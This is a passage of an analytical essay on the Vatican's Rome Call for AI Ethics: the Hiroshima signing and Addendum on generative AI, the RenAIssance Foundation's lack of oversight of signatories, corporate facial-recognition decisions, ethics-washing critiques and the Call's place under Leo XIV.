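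Its programme set aside the first day for talks. Scientists discussed risks and opportunities, and executives from Microsoft, IBM and Cisco discussed practical uses of ethical AI. The speakers on governance included Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology. Experts from the different religions had the last session. On the second day the participants were to hear a survivor of the bomb, lay wreaths at the cenotaph in the Peace Memorial Park and then hold the signing there, with a short statement from one member of each religion.

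In its closing release, under the same title, the Holy See Press Office counted eleven world religions, sixteen new signatories, thirteen nations and more than 150 participants. The thirteen nations and the representatives of the Japanese government attended but did not sign. The organisers were also inconsistent about the eleven religions. The Vatican's version of the release mentions Buddhism, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and the Bahá'í faith. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) leaves out Zoroastrianism and adds Shinto, Confucianism and Sikhism. With Christianity, Judaism and Islam, the two versions together name ten religions.

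The organisers also presented the Hiroshima Appeal. It repeats that people should use AI only for the good of humanity and the planet, and it urges the international community to settle conflicts peacefully so that all armed conflict ceases at once. The 2020 Call had no passage on military uses of AI. The Hiroshima Appeal addresses both AI and war, but it gives governments little help in deciding specific questions, such as whether a drone may choose its own target.

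### The Hiroshima Addendum

The other new text was the Hiroshima Addendum, which applies the six principles to generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video). Benanti was to present it on the first day. The full text, about a page long, is in Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum*.

*Transparency* changed the most. In 2020 it meant that a system should in principle be explainable. Under the Addendum, anything a machine generates, however lifelike, "must be immediately recognizable to each user". The original Call already required that people know when they are interacting with a machine, but someone who sees a fake photograph of a politician on a social network is not interacting with one. The new rule covers the photograph if a person who merely looks at it counts as a user. The word "immediately" also seems to exclude hidden marks that only special software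 can find. Unlike most of the 2020 principles, the new rule is easy to test by showing people the picture and asking whether they can tell that a machine made it.

It is hard to decide what counts as machine-made, and the Addendum sets no threshold. One journalist writes an article and has a chatbot correct the grammar, while another gives the chatbot three notes and publishes the result. If both articles carry the same label, readers will learn little from it.

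The Addendum renames the Call's principle of responsibility *accountability* and applies it to where content comes from. It cites false news during the pandemic and recent elections, and calls for standards to certify the source and authenticity of digital content and a reliable method for tracing its origin and history. The 2020 text contains nothing similar. The proposal goes beyond labeling AI output, since it would also help photographers prove that their pictures are genuine.

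For such tracing, a camera or image generator could attach a digitally signed record to each file, and editing software could add an entry for every change. A newspaper that receives a picture could then check the signatures to see which device made it and whether someone later cropped it. The record cannot show whether the photographer staged the scene. It also disappears if someone takes a screenshot, so a picture without a record may still be genuine. Text is harder to trace because anyone can retype it, which may be why the drafters gave images, video and audio as examples, but not text. They wrote only that "there is a need" for a tracing method and did not assign the work to anyone.

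The drafters shifted the focus of *inclusion* from individual needs to cultures, traditions and languages, which they said generative tools must respect as a human heritage. A chatbot that writes well in English but badly in Quechua would fall short of this even if it treated each user politely. The subject would understandably appeal to a gathering of religions, many of which have sacred texts and rites in languages with few speakers.

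The Addendum made *Impartiality* somewhat more demanding by requiring that content avoid "perpetuating or amplifying existing biases". Suppose 60% of the doctors in an image generator's training pictures are men. If 90% of the doctors it draws are men, it amplifies the imbalance. If 60% are, it matches those pictures but arguably still perpetuates the imbalance. To avoid that, the developer would have to choose another proportion, and the Addendum contains no guidance on which one.

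The drafters did less with the remaining principles. *Reliability* now "requires special attention", which is weaker than the original demand that systems be able to work reliably, and the text does not address chatbots that confidently state falsehoods. *Security and privacy* again protects "users", but a novelist whose books went into the training data, or a woman whose face appears in somebody else's fake video, may never have used the system.

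According to the advance notice, the Addendum was to become an integral part of the Rome Call. It is unclear from the notice whether organisations that had signed the 2020 text had to agree to the change. Microsoft, IBM and Cisco had speakers on the programme in Hiroshima, but that does not show that they accepted a new duty to label content. Qualcomm and Salesforce joined later, so the Addendum should apply to them more clearly, although there is no mention of it in the announcement of Salesforce's signature.

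### Does the Call represent most people?

In the closing release, the organisers claimed that the Rome Call's platform was "representative of most people on the planet". They said that leaders representing all major religions had signed, and cited a Pew Research Center figure that 85 percent of the world's population identifies with a religious tradition.

The conclusion does not follow, even if the figure is exact. People who tell a survey that they are Buddhist or Muslim have not authorised anyone to sign documents about AI for them, and several of the religions have no single head who could accept such an authorisation. If the head of a branch with 5 million members signed the Call, and the whole religion had 100 million followers, the organisers would count all 100 million by the same reasoning. At most 5 million of them would have a leader who signed, and that leader probably would not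 have consulted them.

The signatories had very different kinds of authority. The Chief Rabbinate is an Israeli state institution with no power over Jewish communities abroad, and Weisz was one member of its council. Al-Mahfoudh bin Abdallah could speak for the Abu Dhabi forum, but unlike Abdallah bin Bayyah, who did not sign, he did not chair the Fatwa Council. Neither man leads the world's Muslims. The archbishop of Canterbury leads the Church of England and has great influence among Anglicans elsewhere, but cannot give orders to their churches. Welby left office in January 2025, and it is unclear whether his signature binds his successor. Even the Catholic signature came from an academy whose texts do not bind Catholics.

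The signings better support the more modest claim that leaders from many traditions read the six principles and found nothing in them that their religion would have to reject. This counts against the suspicion that the Call is a Catholic text in neutral language, or a purely Western one. But the principles were easy to agree to because they are vague. Hardly any religion would object to making software reliable. If the Call had included a position on government surveillance, for instance, it might have lost some of the sixteen signatures.

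### What a religious signature can do

A company that signs can change its own products, which a rabbi or bishop cannot do for it. It can, for example, label generated images or delay a release until the error rate falls. The joining terms reflect this difference, since it is fairly clear what Salesforce might report under "concrete commitments" but much less clear what a religion would.

Religious bodies have other advantages. They do not usually sell AI, so they can criticise a product without being suspected of promoting a rival. They can also ask whether anyone should build it at all, a question that a company with investors has reason to avoid. They also teach, and a warning about fake videos from a local imam or parish priest may reach elderly people who would never read a technology company's guidelines. Those that run hospitals, schools and charities buy software, and can insist on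 the Call's principles in the contract.

The religious signatories' independence is most useful if they are willing to hold companies to their commitments, and the signing ceremonies make that slightly awkward. Executives from Microsoft and IBM took part in the events at the Vatican and in Hiroshima, and a company gains some moral standing from appearing beside religious leaders. The organisers' press releases record no criticism of any company that signed, which is to be expected of press releases. But a religious leader who wanted to hold a fellow signatory to its word would eventually have to speak publicly.

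The Academy for Life has since extended its partnership with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. On 16 November 2026 the two signed a memorandum of understanding to cooperate more closely on the ethics of AI, with dialogue between religions at its centre, according to the RenAIssance Foundation. They had signed an earlier memorandum, on ethical issues in research and development, in May 2023, when Paglia met Abdallah bin Bayyah in Abu Dhabi, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

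They had also discussed closer work on AI at the Vatican in June 2026. Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Vatican’s Pontifical Academy for Life discuss cooperation* (2026), a report from the UAE's state news agency, placed those talks "within the framework of the UAE's vision" under the country's president. The UAE invests heavily in AI, so a forum this close to its government may be heard by the people who pay for AI systems and decide how to use them. But the forum may also find it harder than most religious bodies to object when the government misuses those systems.

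## Who checks that signatories keep the Call, and has it changed anything?

The Rome Call does not appoint anyone to check on its signatories. The RenAIssance Foundation sets the terms for joining and publishes the signatories' names, but monitoring them is not among its stated aims, which are to spread the Call and to encourage reflection on technology.

### The RenAIssance Foundation

Pope Francis established the RenAIssance Foundation on 12 April 2021, a little over a year after the first signatures, on a proposal from Archbishop Paglia. The foundation says it is a registered non-profit in Vatican City State with "public canonical juridical personality". In canon law, a Church authority creates such a body, which then acts in the Church's name. The foundation has its seat at the Academy for Life and is an "instrumental entity" of the academy, meaning it exists to serve the academy's purposes.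 It could not be an independent monitor, because the academy both wrote and signed the Call.

The foundation and the academy share an address and some of the same people. Father Andrea Ciucci is secretary general of both, and Paolo Benanti was the foundation's scientific director in 2023. Renzo Pegoraro was the academy's chancellor when Francis set up the foundation, and has been the academy's president since succeeding Paglia in May 2025.

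The RenAIssance Foundation's finances are harder to judge because its *Mission Report*, which covers October 2022 to October 2023, gives no figures for income or spending. Fundraising is one of the foundation's aims, and the report ends by inviting donations. If a company that had signed the Call were also a large donor, the foundation would have a reason to go easy on it. Published accounts would show whether any signatory is a large donor.

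Most of the activities in the *Mission Report* are events. More than 130 people from 40 institutions attended the university summit at Notre Dame in October 2022, and eight of the 28 universities there signed the Call. Brad Smith of Microsoft promoted three videos about the Call on his social media. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general appointed Benanti to a 38-member advisory body on AI, which was to assess risks and options for international governance. That appointment may have been a better way to bring the Call's ideas to governments than any signing ceremony, although the UN chose Benanti as an expert and did not adopt the Call.

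The foundation also has a study centre. Simona Bonini Baldini wrote its first paper, "The migrant's digital shadow" (translated from the Italian), in April 2023. It is about the use of AI to manage migration. For a second part, the centre planned to interview the German federal office for migration and refugees, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and the Immigration Policy Lab, a research group. This is the most promising item in the *Mission Report* for anyone interested in how AI systems treat people. The German office decides asylum claims, so an interviewer could ask it about the language tests that had worried Vatican officials. But the office is apparently not a signatory, and even a critical study of it would not show whether Microsoft or IBM had kept the Call.

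More recently, the foundation has moved into teaching. Its three-year agreement with the UN-mandated University for Peace took effect on 1 February 2026. It provides for postgraduate courses, conferences, staff and student exchanges, and joint publications, but each programme needs a further agreement. Ciucci presented the agreement in Rome on 14 March and announced a master's programme on peace, AI, ethics and dialogue between religions. In the RenAIssance Foundation's *Peace and AI* (2026), he described the Call as a concrete method of dialogue between different worlds as well as a statement of principles, so by his standard a well-attended conference already counts as a success.

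### The promise to report

The terms for joining are stricter than Ciucci describes. The RenAIssance Foundation says an organisation must make concrete commitments and promote the Call, and must also report its initiatives "according to the principles of transparency and accountability". The terms do not specify who receives the reports, how often they are due or whether the public may read them.

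It is also unclear what a report has to contain. Suppose one company reports that it tested its recruitment software on 10,000 past applications, found that the software rejected qualified women four percentage points more often than qualified men, and delayed the release by two months to fix this. Another reports that it held three workshops on inclusion. Both have reported an initiative, but only the first has given outsiders something to check. It has also admitted to a fault that the second company may share.

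The terms do not provide for outside audits, public complaints or the removal of signatories. They require that an applicant has not acted against the principles, and a foundation that took this seriously would sometimes have to refuse applicants. But the requirement covers only conduct before signing, and it is unclear what would happen if a company later built a discriminatory system. The foundation could presumably remove the company's name from the website.

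The *Mission Report* describes what the foundation did in a year, but it does not assess how any signatory applied the principles either.

### What the companies have done

Signatories have clearly kept the promise to promote the Call. IBM helped organise the university summit, Smith circulated the videos, and executives from both companies spoke at the religious signings.

Evidence that they apply the principles because of the Call is much weaker. On the day of the Hiroshima signing, IBM (2024) announced in a press release that it was recommitting to the Call. It describes an AI ethics board with risk assessments, guidelines and staff training, and says it applies its approach to ethics to products such as watsonx, its AI platform, and Granite, its family of language models. These measures are real and more specific than anything in the six principles. But IBM dates its own Principles for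 Trust and Transparency to 2018 and presents the ethics board as part of the same early work. The release does not identify any product that IBM changed, delayed or dropped because of the Call.

Companies are more likely to use press releases to publicize achievements than to admit failures, so if the Call had led IBM to redesign something, the company had strong reason to mention it in its release. IBM's staff may still have used the Call in decisions that the company never made public.

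The way the foundation chooses members makes any effect of the Call harder to detect. It looks for organisations that have already shown, "over time, and through concrete actions", that they want to invest in AI ethics. Such a company will probably have an ethics board and a set of principles before it signs. If Cisco, Qualcomm or Salesforce publishes an impressive account of its safeguards, that may show only that the foundation chose a company already committed to AI ethics. Better evidence would be a change that a company made soon after signing and itself linked to the Call, and that similar companies outside the Call did not make.

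### Facial recognition

One case seems at first to meet this standard. Facial recognition is the Call's only example of a technology that needs new regulation. About three months after signing, the Call's two corporate founders restricted their sales of the technology. On 8 June 2020 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of the US Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. On 11 June Smith said that Microsoft would not sell the technology to US police departments until the US had a national law on it that was grounded in human rights.

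The reasons they gave suggest that the Call did not prompt their decisions. Krishna wrote his letter about racial justice and police reform during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer on 25 May. He opposed the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance and racial profiling, and appealed to IBM's own principles from 2018. Smith had been asking for laws on facial recognition since 2018, so he probably did not take his condition from the Call, although it resembles the Call's request for regulation where human rights are at risk.

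Amazon, the most useful comparison, had not signed the Call, yet on 10 June, between the other two announcements, it suspended police use of its facial recognition software for a year. All three companies acted within four days, and all were under pressure from the protests. The Call may have made the decision slightly easier for the two that had signed, but their decisions can be explained without it.

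The Call would also do little to prevent a reversal. The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020), published three days after the signing, pointed out that the document proposes no restrictions on facial recognition. Microsoft could start selling the software to US police again without clearly breaking the Call, as long as it kept encouraging regulation. The companies therefore went further in June 2020 than their signatures required.

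IBM still raised the subject when it discussed ethics at the Vatican. In January 2023 Darío Gil, the company's research director, contrasted software that finds tumours with facial recognition used for nefarious purposes, Catholic News Service reported. An IBM employee who opposed a questionable contract could quote him or the Call. It is plausible that the Call has had this kind of influence, but outsiders would find it almost impossible to detect.

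### A good name at little cost

The main charge against the Call is ethics washing, or using ethical promises to deflect criticism and avoid regulation. The Next Web made this charge against the Rome Call by name, arguing that Microsoft already had principles much like the Call's six, so signing required nothing new of the company, while the pope's blessing added prestige. Large technology companies had also realised that regulation was coming and hoped to shape it, and a text that welcomes new rules without proposing any suits that purpose.

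Some of the coverage supports the point about prestige. TechRadar's *The Pope is getting on the AI bandwagon* said that the Vatican had "teamed up with Microsoft and IBM" to promote ethical AI, which is publicity few companies could buy.

In Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020), which covered the signing, a spokesperson for the academy called the document a "first step toward awareness and engagement" with other companies and international institutions. IBM was already calling for "targeted regulation" of AI. These replies answer part of the charge, because a company that asks for regulation is not simply trying to prevent it, and nobody should expect a first step to include inspectors. But the Call is now almost seven years old, and calling it a first step becomes a weaker defence each year that the terms for joining go without any outside check.

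Whether the Call is ethics washing depends largely on what the signatories did with it afterwards. The charge would be strong if Microsoft or IBM had told legislators that a law was unnecessary because they had signed in Rome. The Next Web gave no such example, but its article appeared only three days after the signing, too early to expect one. Its example of a company shaping regulation was Facebook, which had not signed. The article did show that companies could sign without giving up much, which makes ethics washing possible but doesn't prove that it happened.

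Other critics addressed AI principles in general. Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review wrote in 2019, before the Call existed, that many guidelines were vague and hard to implement and that superficial promises were replacing action. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, told Axios that technology companies needed binding, detailed policies. Her institute wanted companies to open their technology to outside researchers and protect whistleblowers.

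Both of the institute's proposals would suit the Rome Call. The foundation's published activities suggest that it has no engineers to inspect a language model, but it could require signatories to let university researchers do so, and several universities have signed. It could also ask companies to promise not to punish employees who report a breach. Neither change would cost the foundation much money. The Call might lose some signatories, but the public would learn something useful from the companies' refusal.

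A related criticism is that the principles are too general for anyone to break. That is mostly true of reliability and inclusion, but less true of the rule that people must know when they are dealing with a machine, since a journalist could prove a breach by recording a phone call. The journalist could publish the recording, but there is nowhere to file a complaint.

Ciucci's idea of the Call as a method of dialogue offers a different defence. Executives may speak more frankly to a host who does not grade them, and a religious leader may learn more from such a conversation than from an audit. This is a reasonable purpose for a foundation, but it fits badly with joining terms that require concrete commitments and accountability, and with public announcements that a company has committed itself to six principles. If dialogue is the purpose, the foundation should present a signature more as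 a sign of membership than as a guarantee.

### Is an ethical code enough?

Critics inside the Church have a different complaint, that ethical codes are not enough by themselves. In Catholic News Service's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026), Bishop Antonio Staglianò, the president of the Pontifical Academy of Theology, called a set of ethical guidelines by itself "a cold code of regulations". He expected profit-driven technology giants to "manipulate it, bypass it and exploit it as they please", and he asked who had ever abided by the many beautiful charters of human rights. Leo XIV had told the same academy in September 2025 that "an exclusively ethical approach" to AI was not enough, because ethics needs an account of what a human being is. Both were discussing ethical codes or approaches in general, not the Rome Call.

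The Call is still open to this criticism, because it takes human dignity from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without explaining where that dignity comes from. Suppose a company sells a talking companion for lonely elderly people. If the device tells users it is a machine, works reliably, treats them all equally and keeps their conversations private, it seems to satisfy the six principles. Someone who believes that human beings are made for relationships with one another could still object that families will visit less often once the device is in the house. That objection is central to an account of the person, but the principles barely address it.

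It is less clear that such an account would solve the problem Staglianò started from. A company willing to manipulate a short code could just as easily ignore a long work of theology. His remedy, a change of heart, would help, but nobody can bring one about on demand. Human rights charters have had more effect where a court can enforce them, as the European Court of Human Rights does for the European Convention, so their history supports the case for enforcement at least as much as the case for theology.

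The academy could reply that it has never offered the Call in isolation. The foundation's purpose since 2021 has been "anthropological and ethical reflection", and Pegoraro argued in May 2026 that truly human innovation protects people's dignity and freedom instead of treating them as data points. The critics want this kind of account, but it appears in a speech, not in the Call the companies signed. Adding it to the Call in explicitly Christian terms would probably drive away some of the other religions and perhaps most of the companies.

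### The Call under Leo XIV

Leo published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026, a week after Staglianò spoke. An encyclical is a formal letter of papal teaching, so it has an authority among Catholics that the Rome Call lacks. In it, Leo calls for a global effort to regulate AI and urges governments, developers and civil society not to leave the key decisions to technology elites, as Clarke reported in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). He also condemns the use of AI in warfare, a subject the 2020 Call does not discuss.

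Pegoraro presented the Call and the encyclical as parts of the same effort. On the day the encyclical came out, he told a conference at the Lateran Palace that the Call "finds very strong confirmation today", according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026). He meant that events had confirmed the Call's concerns, which is fair, but that doesn't mean the Call had changed how anyone builds AI. He gave no example of a company that had acted on it.

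The choice of speakers at the encyclical's presentation may matter more for the Call's future. One was Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which does not appear to have signed the Call. In 2020 the Call was the Vatican's main way of engaging technology companies. Six years later, a leading AI developer could take part in the launch of a papal document without signing anything. This kind of participation may well allow franker discussion than a signing ceremony, but it produces no written commitment.

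The Rome Declaration of July 2026 is a separate document. Clarke reported that Nobel laureates and other experts used it to ask for, among other things, a treaty against the reckless integration of AI into nuclear command systems.

The Vatican's Interdicasterial Commission on AI, which first met on 17 June 2026, brings together four dicasteries and three academies (the Academy for Life, the science academy and the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences). The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, under Cardinal Michael Czerny, coordinates it in its first year. The dicastery's account of the meeting, *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), mentions the Rome Call once, as part of a path already begun, and contains no plan to check what companies have done with it. The participants wanted the commission to share information within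 the Holy See and to support initiatives elsewhere. Possible first steps included a survey of existing projects and guidelines for the Holy See's own use of AI.

The guidelines could still provide a practical test of the Call if the commission required Vatican offices to ask software suppliers how their products meet each of the six principles before buying them. If the supplier were Microsoft or IBM, the Holy See would be asking a signatory for evidence, and it could choose to buy from another company.
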